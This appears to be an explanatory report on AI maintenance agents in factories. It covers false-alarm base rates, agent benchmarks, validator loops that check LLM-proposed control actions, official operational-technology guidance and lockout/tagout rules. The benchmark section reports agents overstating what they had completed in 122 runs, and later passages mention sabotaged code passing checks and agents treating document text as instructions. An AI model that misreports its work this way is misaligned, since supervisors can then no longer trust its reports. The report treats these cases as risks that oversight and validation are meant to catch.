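The general formula is:

share of alarms that are real = s·p / [s·p + f·(1 − p)]

Here p is the share of machines that will fail, s is the share of failures the detector catches, and f is the share of healthy machines it wrongly flags. Healthy machines outnumber failing ones by 99 to 1, so even a small f produces more false alarms than real ones. If only one machine in 1,000 failed, fewer than 2% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

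Moving the threshold reduces either false alarms or missed failures but increases the other. The table extends the example on the assumption that the scores of healthy and failing machines form two bell curves of equal width, and that each alarm takes 20 minutes to check.

| Threshold | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Checking time per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
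| Low | 9.8 | 0.2 | 198 | 5% | 69 hours |
| Medium (the example) | 9.0 | 1.0 | 49.5 | 15% | 19.5 hours |
| High | 7.3 | 2.7 | 9.9 | 42% | 6 hours |
| Very high | 4.4 | 5.6 | 1 | 81% | 2 hours |

Raising the threshold from medium to high saves about 14 hours of checking a week, but the plant misses nearly two more failures. Lowering it from medium to low adds about 61 hours of checking for each extra failure caught. That can still be worthwhile if a failure would stop an assembly line overnight, at the cost per minute that GE Appliances gave. However, one supervisor does not have 69 hours a week for checking, and people may check less carefully when nearly every alarm is false. A plant can set low thresholds for machines whose failure would be very expensive and higher ones for machines with a standby.

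A false-alarm rate also means little without a time period. The 5% in the example applies to a whole week. If the detector instead checked every machine hourly and wrongly flagged 5% of the healthy ones each time, it would raise about 50 false alarms an hour, or nearly 1,200 a day.

### Alarm floods

An alarm flood is a burst of alarms that arrive faster than a person can deal with them. The two main guides to preventing floods come from process plants such as refineries. ISA-18.2 is a standard from the International Society of Automation, and EEMUA 191 is a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. Both are written for an operator who watches a control system throughout a shift, so their limits apply only roughly to a maintenance supervisor.

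Under both guides, an average of about one alarm every ten minutes per operator, or roughly 150 a day, is likely to be acceptable. Two every ten minutes is about the most an operator can manage over a long period. ISA-18.2 defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and its target is to have floods less than 1% of the time.

The 58 weekly alarms in the example are far below these limits, so a supervisor could check them all, but would spend most of that time on healthy machines. With hourly scoring, the same detector would raise about eight alarms every ten minutes, day and night, on top of the plant's other alarms.

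ISA-18.2 also reserves the word "alarm" for conditions that need a timely response from the operator. A slow rise in vibration that can wait until Monday therefore belongs on a maintenance list, so that it doesn't obscure urgent alarms.

Alarm floods often have one underlying cause. If a cooling-water supply fails, dozens of healthy machines may overheat within minutes, each raising several alarms. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales.

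Software can group related alarms and show the supervisor a single line, such as "cooling water lost, 40 machines affected". But an unrelated fault can end up in the group. If a vacuum pump's bearings overheat for a separate reason during the cooling failure, its alarm looks like the other 39, and restoring the water will not fix the pump. The supervisor needs to be able to open the group and see each alarm, and the software should flag any machine that stays hot after the water is restored.

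### How a maintenance agent investigates

To diagnose the pump, a maintenance agent would typically retrieve the last month of vibration data, look up which failures cause high vibration, and search past work orders for similar problems. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (Zhou and Patel, 2026) describes an IBM agent that does this for 11 chillers, which supply cold water to a building's cooling system.

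An engineer's request must name a machine, a task and a period. The agent then writes a short program to fetch or analyse the records, runs it, reads the result and chooses the next step. It can call ready-made functions that find repeated failures, check whether certain alerts tend to come before certain repairs, and suggest jobs to do together. One function turns alerts into recommended work orders by matching each alert to a type of failure and ranking the results by how frequent and severe the alerts are. Frequency can mislead because a loose sensor that triggers an alert every few minutes could rank above a bearing that triggered only one alert.

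Past work orders are useful evidence but often messy. Many of the chiller orders were free text full of jargon, with no code for the type of failure. Zhou and Patel used language models and an international standard to draw up 137 failure and maintenance codes, and then labelled the old orders with them. An agent that searches by code depends on those labels. If an old repair to a sensor bracket carries the code for bearing wear, the agent will count it as evidence for worn bearings, and the supervisor will probably see only the count.

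Some newer systems coordinate several agents in one investigation. In November, NVIDIA (2026) published a Factory Operations Blueprint, a reference design for a "factory manager" agent that connects to a plant's existing data and directs more specialised agents. An AI-generated summary on the company's page describes an example from a circuit-board line. After an inspection camera raises an alert, one agent inspects the board again, another arranges for a robot to carry it to rework, and a third looks for the cause and writes a report with evidence and a recommended correction.

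Under the blueprint, developers at each plant define which decisions need an operator's review, so two factories using the same design could have very different oversight. By the reversibility test, moving a board to rework could reasonably be automatic, but adjusting or repairing the machine that damaged it should usually wait until a person has read the report.

### How agents score on tests

*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents can answer the questions that maintenance engineers ask. Over 18 months, the IBM-led team worked with reliability engineers to write 141 tasks about four chillers and two air-handling units in a data centre. The agents could search 2.3 million sensor readings, 53 records of how components fail, and about 4,200 work orders covering 11 years. Four specialised agents handled sensor data, failure types, forecasting and work orders,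 and a fifth coordinated them. A separate language model graded the answers.

One task is to forecast a chiller's energy use. The chiller was not running in the days before the forecast period, so the right answer is that there is not enough data. Maintenance agents need to handle such questions well, because an invented forecast would look as tidy on a supervisor's screen as a sound one.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did best in the main comparison, completing 65% of the tasks. Its score fell to 38% when it had to plan all its steps in advance instead of adjusting as it went. In about 881 recorded runs, Patel and colleagues found 122 cases in which an agent overstated what it had completed. A supervisor therefore can't treat "exhaust checked" in an agent's summary as proof that the agent checked the exhaust. One model's score rose from 59% to 66% when the specialised agents could ask the coordinating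 agent for clarification.

A later competition used the same framework, with all entries running on Meta's older LLaMA-3-70B model. Teams competed on public tasks, and the organisers then tested the best entries on hidden tasks about unfamiliar types of equipment. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) report in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* that public scores did not predict hidden ones in the track for carrying out plans (correlation −0.13). With only 13 teams, this is weak evidence that no relationship exists. Still, the public leader fell from 73% on the public tasks to 45% on the hidden ones, which is a reason to test an agent on a plant's own machines before relying on a published score.

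These scores are for old models. A more recent test, *PHMForge*, has 99 tasks involving equipment such as engines, motors, bearings and batteries. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.8% of them (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The tasks differ from AssetOpsBench's and people scored the results by hand, so the rise from 65% to 80.8% does not measure progress between the models.

Without the specialised analysis tools, the same model solved only 25% of the tasks. Most failures across the models tested came from using the right tools in the wrong order. On motor faults, Claude was right 71.4% of the time, compared with 83.6% for a published baseline. Completion fell from 84.1% on familiar kinds of tasks to 42.7% when the agent had to apply methods for bearings to motors. The tasks include no pumps. Some of the correct answers come from the same algorithms that the agent can call as tools,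 which may make the test easier than diagnosis in a plant.

### What better-organised data changes

Some mistakes come from the way a plant stores its data. If sensor lists, failure types and work orders are in separate files, the agent has to work out which sensor belongs to which pump. A knowledge graph stores these links explicitly, so a simple database query can answer a question such as "which sensors would detect overheating?"

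In *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) converted AssetOpsBench's data into a knowledge graph. The language model wrote a query, the database ran it, and the model put the result into words. They report that GPT-4-class models improved from 65% to 82–83% on 139 of the benchmark's tasks.

That gain is probably overstated, because the two figures come from different scoring methods. When Mandarapu and Kunkunuru used IBM's grading rules, GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 for task completion, compared with IBM's 0.65, though the grader was still a different language model. For retrieving the right data, GPT-4.1 scored 0.51 to IBM's 0.77, partly because a database query cannot run a forecast.

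The wording of the instructions also mattered. The graph system passed 55% of the tasks with the first version of the instructions and 83% after two rounds of revision on the same tasks. The results come from a single run on clean data, using a database that belongs to the authors' own company. A version of the system with no language model passed 99%, but its developers had written rules for these kinds of questions in advance, and 53 of its 139 answers did not use the graph.

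Better-organised data probably helps an agent find facts, particularly when the answer involves counting records or following links between machines. But an agent that answers benchmark questions well may still be poor at repairing machines. For example, it can correctly report that a pump has had three bearing replacements and still be wrong about why the pump is vibrating now.

### When an agent overrules a better program

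Many plants have specialised diagnostic programs, and a maintenance agent may read their output and combine it with other evidence. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) tested whether this improves the diagnosis. Seven recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, diagnosed 150 runs of a simulated chemical plant, first alone and then with a specialised program's answer.

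On average, the language models were right 64.7% of the time alone and 77.4% of the time when given the program's answer. The program alone was right 83.3% of the time, so adding a language model made the final diagnosis worse. Always choosing the correct answer when either the model or the program had it would have given 92.8%.

The models' main error was failing to adopt the program's correct diagnoses. In 295 cases, the program was right and the model's first diagnosis was wrong, and the model's final answer was still wrong in 140 of them. In the 99 cases where the model was right at first and the program was wrong, the model switched to a wrong answer in only 15. Telling the models to weigh both sources did not improve accuracy. Also reminding them of their first diagnosis lowered accuracy to 72.2%, because they kept their original answers even more often.

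Kim chose the program because it made enough mistakes to study, so the gap could be smaller or larger in a real plant. The models showed the opposite weakness in a small check on data from a real semiconductor etching tool, where deliberately wrong advice overturned 6 of their 23 correct judgements.

A supervisor should therefore see the specialised program's diagnosis separately, not just the agent's combined conclusion. Kim's counts imply that when the program and the model independently gave the same diagnosis, that diagnosis was right at least 88% of the time. When only one was right, it was the program in three cases out of four. A disagreement between them is a good reason to send somebody to look at the machine.

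### How a supervisor can judge a diagnosis

An independent measurement can filter out most false alarms. In the base-rate example, if a second, fully independent test were just as accurate as the first, it would confirm about 8 of the 9 real alarms and only 2 or 3 of the 49 false ones. About 77% of the confirmed alarms would then be real, compared with 15% of the original 58.

If the second test relies on the same sensor, the benefit is much smaller. Suppose faulty sensors cause half of the false alarms and produce the same error in both tests. About 26 false alarms would then remain after the second test, and only 24% of the confirmed alarms would be real. Even an independent test would reject about one real failure, so a plant should keep watching machines that the second test clears.

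Physical checks are most useful when they separate the possible causes. The robot's thermal camera showed a hot bearing housing on the vacuum pump. A loose vibration sensor is unlikely to be the only fault, because it would not heat the pump, but worn bearings or a blocked exhaust could. Another thermal photograph would add little, while a pressure reading from the exhaust pipe could show which of the two is the cause before anyone orders a four-hour repair.

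To choose such a check, the supervisor needs to know the other possible causes. A draft work order should list those the agent considered, the evidence against each and any check it could not make. In this case, an entry might be: "Blocked exhaust not ruled out; no pressure reading available." The list may still be incomplete. When Mandarapu and Kunkunuru had a language model fill in missing failure types for ten kinds of equipment, the model sometimes left out one that the correct answer required. They labelled every fact the model supplied, which would let a supervisor tell those facts from the plant's own records.

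Specific physical evidence also seems more useful than a general summary, at least for language models. Kim gave models vibration data from damaged bearings in two forms. One summarised the signal's overall energy and shape, while the other also compared the signal with the frequencies that particular kinds of damage produce. One recording, for example, had a strong peak at 108.4 hertz, close to the 107.3 hertz expected from damage to the bearing's outer ring. When the models had the frequency comparison, wrong advice was about 25 percentage points less likely to make them abandon a correct diagnosis. Regrouping the chemical plant's measurements by subsystem had no clear benefit. Kim did not test people, but a vibration analyst could check a claim that there is a peak at a given frequency far more easily than a claim that the vibration is "abnormal".

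The evidence that explanations help people judge a diagnosis is weak. Kim cites Bansal and colleagues (2021), who found that explanations can make people more likely to accept a computer's answer whether or not it is correct. Their participants worked on text classification and law-school admission questions, so the result may not apply to technicians who know the machine. Several industrial systems now explain the cause of an alarm in words, but according to Kim, their evaluations mainly measure things such as diagnostic accuracy or report quality. A plant could test the effect on its own staff by showing supervisors a mix of correct and incorrect past diagnoses, with and without explanations, and counting how many incorrect ones they reject.

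## Checking a proposed action before it is carried out

Even a correct diagnosis can lead to a bad action. An agent might rightly conclude that a reactor is losing its cooling, then recommend a step that breaks a procedure, relies on a faulty flow meter or comes too late to help. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing industrial agents, therefore assesses the proposed action separately from the diagnosis. An agent that cannot identify the fault may still propose something sensible, such as taking another measurement or calling a person.

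One safeguard is to let a language model propose actions but never carry them out. A separate program, the validator, tests each proposal against plant rules or a simulation, and the control system acts only on proposals that pass. The experiments described below took place mostly in simulated chemical plants, with faults such as failed pumps and blocked pipes. The agents responded by switching equipment or changing flows and temperatures. None attempted a mechanical repair, so the results are relevant to stopping the vacuum pump but not to changing its bearings.

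### The loop of proposals and checks

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, tested this design on two simulated plants. One copies a laboratory mixing unit in which a main pump empties three tanks into a fourth, with a bypass pump as an alternative. If the main pump fails, the loop works like this:

1. Fault context. Conventional monitoring software reports the failed pump, the tank levels and the current operating state.
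2. Plant knowledge. A database query retrieves the operating states that can come next, and the pumps and valves that each one uses.
3. Proposal. The language model chooses a state, such as emptying the tank through the bypass, and lists the equipment to switch on.
4. Validation. A simulation applies the proposal to the faulty plant, and fixed rules check the result against the plant's limits and interlocks.
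5. Rejection with reasons. If a check fails, the validator reports which one.
6. New proposal. The language model tries again with those reasons added to its instructions.
7. Fallback. If the permitted attempts run out, an engineered safety system takes over and follows a response that engineers designed in advance.

In Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, the general rule is that the plant carries out an action a only if

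V(x, a, K, M) = accept

Here V is the validator, x is the state of the plant, K is the stored plant knowledge and M is the model used for checking. The validator does not receive the language model's explanation as an input, so a persuasive argument for a bad action should not change the verdict.

The loop finds an answer faster when a rejection includes specific reasons. "Temperature 4 degrees over the limit, cooling valve already fully open" rules out asking for more cooling, while "rejected" alone gives the language model little information. In the tutorial, Vyas and colleagues also suggest limiting repeats of the same kind of failure instead of the total number of attempts. An agent that keeps asking for more cooling would then reach the fallback sooner than one making progress.

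*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) describes an earlier version of the loop in which the fallback could be either a conservative automatic policy or a human operator. The choice matters on a night shift because, if the operator needs ten minutes to respond, the plant has to stay safe for those ten minutes without help.

Some jobs don't need a language model. If a plant already has a rule to stop a pump above a fixed vibration limit, an ordinary controller can apply it faster and more predictably. The design is more useful for unusual combinations of faults that nobody has written a rule for, although those are harder to validate.

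### Rules and simulations

A rule-based validator checks a proposal against a description of the plant. It can check whether a named valve exists, whether the plant can move from its current state to the proposed one, and whether a temperature target is within the permitted range. These checks take very little computation, so the agent can make many attempts. They reliably catch violations of the rules engineers have written down, including a reference to a pump the language model has made up.

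However, rules of this kind don't show how the plant will behave over time. Suppose a reactor produces 100 kilowatts of heat at 75°C, but deposits in its cooling system limit heat removal to 90 kilowatts. An agent proposes lowering the temperature target to 70°C. The permitted range is 60 to 80°C, so a rule-based validator accepts the change. But the cooling valve is already fully open, so the new target can't increase cooling, and the temperature keeps rising. If it takes 8,000 kilojoules to warm the contents by one degree, the surplus 10 kilowatts will raise the temperature by about 4.5 degrees an hour.

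A simulation would show the temperature moving away from its target. The agent could then propose cutting the feed by 15%. If the heat falls in proportion, the reaction will produce 85 kilowatts, which the cooling can handle. This lowers production somewhat, but the reactor keeps running.

Simulation takes longer, and its accuracy depends on the model. If the model includes a clean cooling system that can remove 110 kilowatts, it will predict that the original proposal works. The simulation must also cover a long enough period. The temperature rises by only 2.25 degrees in the first 30 minutes, so a validator that simulates only those 30 minutes and checks only for a breach of the 80°C limit would accept a proposal that breaches it after 67 minutes. Engineers set the minimum simulation time in advance in the framework of Misra and colleagues, and the agent cannot shorten it.

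The validator also has to test for the right thing. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of how AI-written programs are tested before they control equipment, cites a benchmark for industrial controller software in which the obvious rule about valve safety would have passed sabotaged programs that never finish running. A green tick on a supervisor's screen therefore means only that the proposal passed the checks included in the validator.

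Both kinds of validator depend on accurate plant records. In the tutorial, Vyas and colleagues expect collecting diagrams, interlock lists and operating limits to be the largest cost of installing such a system. Software can extract some of this information from documents, but people still have to review the parts that affect safety.

### Results in two simulated plants

The second simulated plant was a cooled stirred-tank reactor, much like the example above. Vyas and colleagues ran each fault ten times with each of two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the number of successful runs.

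| Plant | Fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing module | Failed main pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing module | Weakened main pump | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Mixing module | Blocked line | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing module | Faulty sensor | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Mixing module | Leak | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mixing module | Published total | 60 of 60 | 51 of 60 |
| Reactor | Deposits reducing heat transfer | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
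| Reactor | Weakened pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor | Cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Reactor | Total | 28 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

The five mixing faults account for only 50 of the 60 runs. The other ten, all successful, are probably the fault-free trials that came first. Without them, GPT-4o-mini's success rate drops from 85% to 82% (41 of 50 runs).

The researchers counted a reactor run as a failure if the language model used up its attempts and the fixed fallback took over, even if the reactor kept operating. A failed run therefore did not necessarily harm the simulated plant, and from a supervisor's point of view, the safeguard worked as intended in some of these runs.

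GPT-4o-mini made two kinds of mistakes on the mixing module. With the weakened pump, it correctly chose the bypass route but often switched on the main pump as well, and 71 of its 184 equipment activations were unwanted. With the faulty sensor, it often switched to the bypass when the normal route still worked. Neither model ever left out equipment that the chosen state required. A supervisor reviewing similar proposals should therefore look for unnecessary commands as well as missing ones.

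Rejecting a proposal helped correct some errors but not others. When the cooling valve stuck, GPT-4.1-mini always succeeded, typically after about two more attempts. GPT-4o-mini never recovered in that scenario after the validator rejected a proposal. Repeated attempts can correct a small mistake, but they are less useful if the model has misdiagnosed the fault.

The average run took between 31 and 54 seconds, depending on the fault and the model. A single call to the language model took about two to four seconds, and retrieving data, simulating and checking took up much of the rest. This would be fast enough for the vacuum pump, whose vibration has been rising for a week, but far too slow for an emergency stop.

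The samples are small, so GPT-4o-mini's one-run lead on the reactor deposits is probably due to chance, and ten successes in a row cannot rule out a failure rate of about one in four. The ten runs also repeat the same fault in the same simulated plant, so they give little indication of how an agent would handle other faults or plants. Both models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

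The agents also received the diagnosis from the monitoring software, an advantage that a maintenance agent usually lacks. The success rates therefore measure how well the agents responded to a known fault, and do not include the risk of misdiagnosis, such as treating a loose sensor as a worn bearing.

### Comparing different validators

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested whether the choice of validator makes a difference. The study simulated a chemical plant with a reactor and a distillation column, and gave agents 20 scenarios with up to three faults at once. The agents could not change or bypass the plant's 11 safety functions. Without an agent, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop, at an assumed total cost of $399,000.

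The study compared five arrangements:

- No validator, beyond a check that the plant could carry out the command.
- A judge, which was a second call to the same language model.
- A simulation of the next 30 minutes.
- Rule-based checks of the evidence, hazard, authority and procedure behind the action.
- The same rule-based checks followed by a 30-minute simulation.

With three of the four language models, agents with a validator reduced stops to between five and eight and recovered $209,000 to $265,000. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had 13 stops with no validator, 7 with rule-based checks and 15 with the language-model judge. The judge's two extra stops in 20 could be chance, but there is no sign that it helped. It may have missed the same kinds of errors as the model that wrote the proposals.

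The last arrangement uses a safety margin. For an upper limit, the formula is:

margin = (limit − value)/(limit − normal value)

If a reactor normally runs at 70°C and has a limit of 80°C, its margin at 75°C is 0.5. The validator rejects any action that would cross a limit or reduce the lowest margin by more than 0.2 compared with doing nothing. Suppose the temperature would peak at 75°C without the action and 78°C with it. The action would reduce the margin from 0.5 to 0.2, so the validator would reject it even though the reactor would stay below 80°C.

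Comparing each action with doing nothing is sensible because rejecting an action also has consequences. A validator that rejected everything would prevent all of the agent's mistakes, but the plant would stop in 18 of the 20 scenarios. The simulation-only validator can therefore choose a partial remedy if it improves on doing nothing, and then schedules another decision ten minutes later.

Vyas and Mercangöz tested actions in four scenarios involving a loss of condenser cooling and found no single action that would have worked. An agent can reduce the load on failed cooling equipment, but somebody still has to repair it.

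The conditions were also more favourable than those in a real plant. The simulation used for validation was an exact copy of the simulated plant, which paused while the agent was deciding. A real plant keeps changing during that time, and no model matches it exactly.

### Faults that nobody has modelled

Simulation can test a proposed action only against faults that someone has already modelled, which is its main limit as a method of validation. If the real fault is missing from the model, the validator simulates a different situation and may wrongly approve the action. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and a better language model would not remove it.

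A wrong diagnosis causes a similar problem even when the model includes the real fault. Suppose the agent decides that the vacuum pump has worn bearings and proposes running it more slowly until morning. A simulation of a pump with worn bearings predicts that it will last. If the real fault is a blocked exhaust, that prediction doesn't show whether the pump will last.

A plant could reduce this risk by simulating the action under every possible cause on the agent's list. If slowing the pump is acceptable with worn bearings but dangerous with a blocked exhaust, someone should check the exhaust first. The simulations won't help if the real cause is missing from the list.

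Monitoring after the action begins can catch some of the remaining errors. In the tutorial, Vyas and colleagues recommend comparing the plant's actual behaviour with the prediction during long actions. If the simulation predicted that the bearing housing would cool within 20 minutes and it gets hotter instead, something in the diagnosis or the model is wrong. The system could then stop the action and alert a person, but this works only for actions that are safe to stop partway through.

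Checking mechanical repairs would need a different kind of model. The simulations in these studies predict levels, flows, pressures and temperatures. To validate a bearing replacement, a program would have to predict, for example, whether the bearing will seat correctly or the cover will seal, and none of these experiments included such predictions.

### What a person adds after a validator

A proposal that has passed a good validator should contain fewer obvious mistakes, so a second review adds less if the reviewer only repeats the same checks. A supervisor is unlikely to calculate a reactor's temperature better than a simulation, and should concentrate on what the validator could not test.

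The most important question is whether the assumed fault is real. The validator uses the same data as the agent, so an independent reading is still useful after the validator approves a proposal.

The validator may also lack the local knowledge that the agent lacks. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) demonstrated an assistant that writes programs for industrial controllers. The researchers had to describe the physical layout to it, including the location of the parts magazines, because the list of signals did not include it. In a factory, the missing fact might be that a contractor is working beside the pump tonight.

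A person can also judge whether the validator is checking for the right outcome. Cutting a reactor's feed may satisfy every safety rule but ruin an urgent order that another line could have made. A production manager may prefer to stop the reactor and move the order to that line.

Finally, the approver needs to know which checks the proposal has passed. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes a physics laboratory where every command from an agent needs a digital token. Software checks and simulates routine commands before issuing their tokens, while a person approves sensitive ones. But how thoroughly the software checks a command depends on how the operator has configured each device, and the simulation covers only one possible result for each measurement. Two commands that the software approves on the same apparatus can therefore have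 passed quite different checks.

### What an approval request should contain

The framework of Misra and colleagues requires a structured record of each proposed action, with fields such as evidence, checks, authority, confidence and a recovery plan. A supervisor watching several jobs needs a shorter version that is specific enough to approve or refuse. The table shows a possible request for the vacuum pump, with invented details.

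| Part of the request | Example |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Vibration 3.2 mm/s at 02:04, normally 2.0. Robot's thermal camera shows a hot bearing housing. Blocked exhaust not ruled out; no pressure reading available. |
| Exact action | Stop this pump after the last wafer has left the chamber. Change nothing else. |
| Expected result | Rotor at rest within five minutes and vibration close to zero. If the reading stays high, suspect the sensor. |
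| Way back | A technician can restart the pump if nobody has opened it. The chamber will need a new pressure test. |
| Expiry | 02:35, or earlier if another wafer enters the chamber or the vibration passes the danger limit. |

Like a draft work order, the request should include any evidence against the diagnosis. It should also give the time and source of each reading, so the supervisor can see when two figures come from the same sensor.

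The proposal should state the exact action because language models may add steps, as GPT-4o-mini did with the main pump. Approval to "deal with the bearing problem" could cover anything from slowing the pump to dismantling it. If the agent changes the action after approval, even slightly, it should have to ask for approval again.

A prediction is useful only if it could turn out to be wrong. "Pump condition improves" is too vague to test, but a supervisor can easily check whether the rotor has stopped within five minutes. The automation can use the same test to determine when to halt and report a problem.

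The request should also include the point after which the action can no longer be reversed, which for this pump is when a technician disconnects the gas lines. If an action cannot be reversed at all, the request should show this prominently.

An approval needs to expire because it applies to the plant as it was when the agent made the request. If the supervisor answers 40 minutes later, new wafers may be in the chamber or someone may have begun work nearby. The validator should check the action again just before the plant carries it out, and any important change should cancel the approval. The agent should also state in the request what happens if nobody answers. For example, this pump might keep running unless its vibration reaches a fixed danger limit, at which point an ordinary controller would stop it.

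The decision record should include the request, the answer, the validator's checks and what happened afterwards. In the tutorial, Vyas and colleagues consider such a record essential for industrial use because it lets engineers investigate failures. It may also matter legally if a repair goes wrong.

### Government guidance on AI in plant networks

The most direct official advice on this subject is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The lead agencies, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), published it in December with seven partner bodies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that sense and control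 physical equipment. The advice is voluntary and is mainly for operators of critical infrastructure, such as water and power systems.

The agencies' strongest statement is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. Their reasons are that AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and that language models can produce false but plausible information. By "safety", they mean preventing physical harm to people or property. In the pump job, this would rule out letting a language model decide whether the pump is safe to open. The model could still suggest that the pump's bearings are worn, provided that nobody treats the suggestion as proof that the pump is safe.

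CISA and ASD's ACSC also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, both for safety and because AI may respond too slowly. Problems can also escalate before an operator notices them. In the simulated experiments, no person had to approve an action after the validator passed it to the plant, so a factory following this advice would usually require a person to approve consequential actions before they are carried out. The guidance also recommends having a way to return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails.

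The advice on networks is to send data out of the OT network to the AI system without giving that system permanent access back in. For example, a computer inside the plant could send vibration readings every minute to a separate network where the maintenance agent runs. The agent would analyse them and put a draft work order in the maintenance system. A person inside the plant would decide whether to act on it. An attacker who took over the agent could still produce a false work order, but could not use the same connection to stop a pump.

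The drawback is that the agent cannot stop a failing pump either, however urgent the problem. This is often acceptable for maintenance because a technician has to do the repair anyway, and a controller inside the OT network can handle emergency stops. A plant that wants the agent to issue commands needs a return connection, which should carry as few kinds of command as possible. In *OperAItor*, for example, Vyas and Mercangöz gave agents commands for actions such as changing certain targets within set ranges and starting standby pumps, but none for altering a safety function.

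Separating the networks does not protect the agent from false information. Maintenance agents read work orders, manuals and technicians' notes, which may be out of date or deliberately altered. A language model can treat a false statement as fact, or text in a document as an instruction. Such text can leave the plant along with genuine data.

Plants can limit the damage by treating written claims as unverified. The rule-based validators in *OperAItor* require evidence from a trusted record of measurements and plant data, and a diagnosis written by a language model does not count as evidence. Misra and colleagues add that an agent should never gain more authority by claiming to need it. If an old work order states that someone has locked off the pump's power, the agent may repeat this in its approval request, but the supervisor should not rely on it until a person has checked the lock.

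## Making the machine safe to work on

A technician about to reach inside a pump needs more protection than a maintenance agent's report that the pump is off. A stop command leaves the pump connected to its electricity and gas, so any person or program that can send a start command can restart it. Isolation prevents this by cutting off every energy source and locking each one off.

The US rule on isolation is 29 CFR 1910.147, usually known as lockout/tagout. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, applies it to servicing and maintenance in which an unexpected start or a release of stored energy could harm employees. When OSHA introduced the rule in *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989), it expected the rule to prevent about 122 deaths a year.

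### Isolation step by step

For the vacuum pump, once the chamber above it is empty, the steps are:

1. Shut down. The technician stops the pump with its normal controls and waits for the rotor to come to rest.
2. Disconnect. The technician opens the pump's electrical disconnect switch and closes the valves for process gas, purge gas and cooling water.
3. Lock. The technician puts a padlock on the switch and on each valve, with a tag that names the person who fitted it.
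4. Release stored energy. The technician vents the gas trapped between the valves and the pump, relieves the water pressure, and waits for the capacitors in the motor's drive to discharge.
5. Verify. The technician measures the voltage at the motor, reads the pressure gauges and presses the start button, which should do nothing.

Pressing the start button is a weak test on its own of whether a pump's power has been disconnected. The button also does nothing if an agent has only disabled the pump in software, which leaves the motor cables live. A technician can tell the difference with a voltage meter, provided they have just checked on a live circuit that the meter works.

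For similar reasons, the US rule does not accept push buttons, selector switches or other control-circuit devices as isolation. These devices only signal a controller to cut the power, and the controller may fail or receive a different command. OSHA (2019) repeated this exclusion when it asked for evidence on the subject.

### Personal locks and permits to work

Each person working on the pump fits a personal lock and keeps the key. OSHA calls someone who may do this an authorized employee, defined as "a person who locks out or tags out machines" to service them. Under that definition, a robot or an agent cannot be an authorized employee, even if it closes valves reliably.

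This arrangement gives control over the restart to the person whom a restart could injure. Technicians know whether their own hands are still in the machine, while a supervisor in a control room can only infer it from a screen. If three technicians are working on the pump, the keys to the isolation locks go into a box, and each technician puts a personal lock on the box. Nobody can reach the keys until all three have finished and removed their locks. An employer may remove an absent worker's lock, but only after checking that the worker has left the site and making reasonable efforts to contact them. The worker must also know that the lock has been removed before starting work again.

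A permit to work is a signed document that allows named people to do a particular job at a stated place and time, with stated precautions. It covers matters that a padlock can't. The permit for the pump would list the four isolations, the result of a gas test and any other work nearby. The person in charge of the area signs to hand the pump over, and the technician signs to hand it back.

Permits are especially important when a job lasts longer than a shift. On Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, the day shift removed a relief valve from a pump in July 1988 and closed the opening with a temporary plate. The night shift did not know the valve was missing and started the pump after its twin failed. Lord Cullen's public inquiry concluded that a leak at the plate probably caused the first explosion. The disaster killed 167 people. This evidence comes from the oil industry, but a maintenance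 agent could make the same mistake if its database lists a pump as available while the permit is on paper in another office.

An agent could usefully draft permits and look for conflicts between them. People should still sign the permits, because the technician relies on somebody having looked at the equipment.

### Small jobs and a rule under revision

Full isolation is slow, so the rule has an exception for minor servicing during normal production. The work must be routine, repetitive and integral to production, and the employer must provide other effective protection. Clearing a stuck label from a packing machine several times an hour might qualify, if opening the guard stops the machine and only the worker at the guard can restart it. According to OSHA's guidance page *Lockout/Tagout*, a job that does not meet every condition of the exception requires full isolation. Replacing a pump's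 bearings would not qualify. Freeing a maintenance robot's jammed tool probably wouldn't either, since it is not a routine part of production.

OSHA is preparing to revise the rule. In its 2019 request, it asked when control-circuit devices could safely replace isolation and whether new kinds of robots required changes to the rule. The July 2026 federal regulatory agenda schedules a proposed rule for November, according to Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda*, and the proposal will probably cover computer-based controls. The agenda entry, reproduced in SAFTENG's *OSHA Plans to submit another NPRM for LOTO in November*, classifies the proposal as deregulatory. The existing requirements still apply after a rule is proposed.

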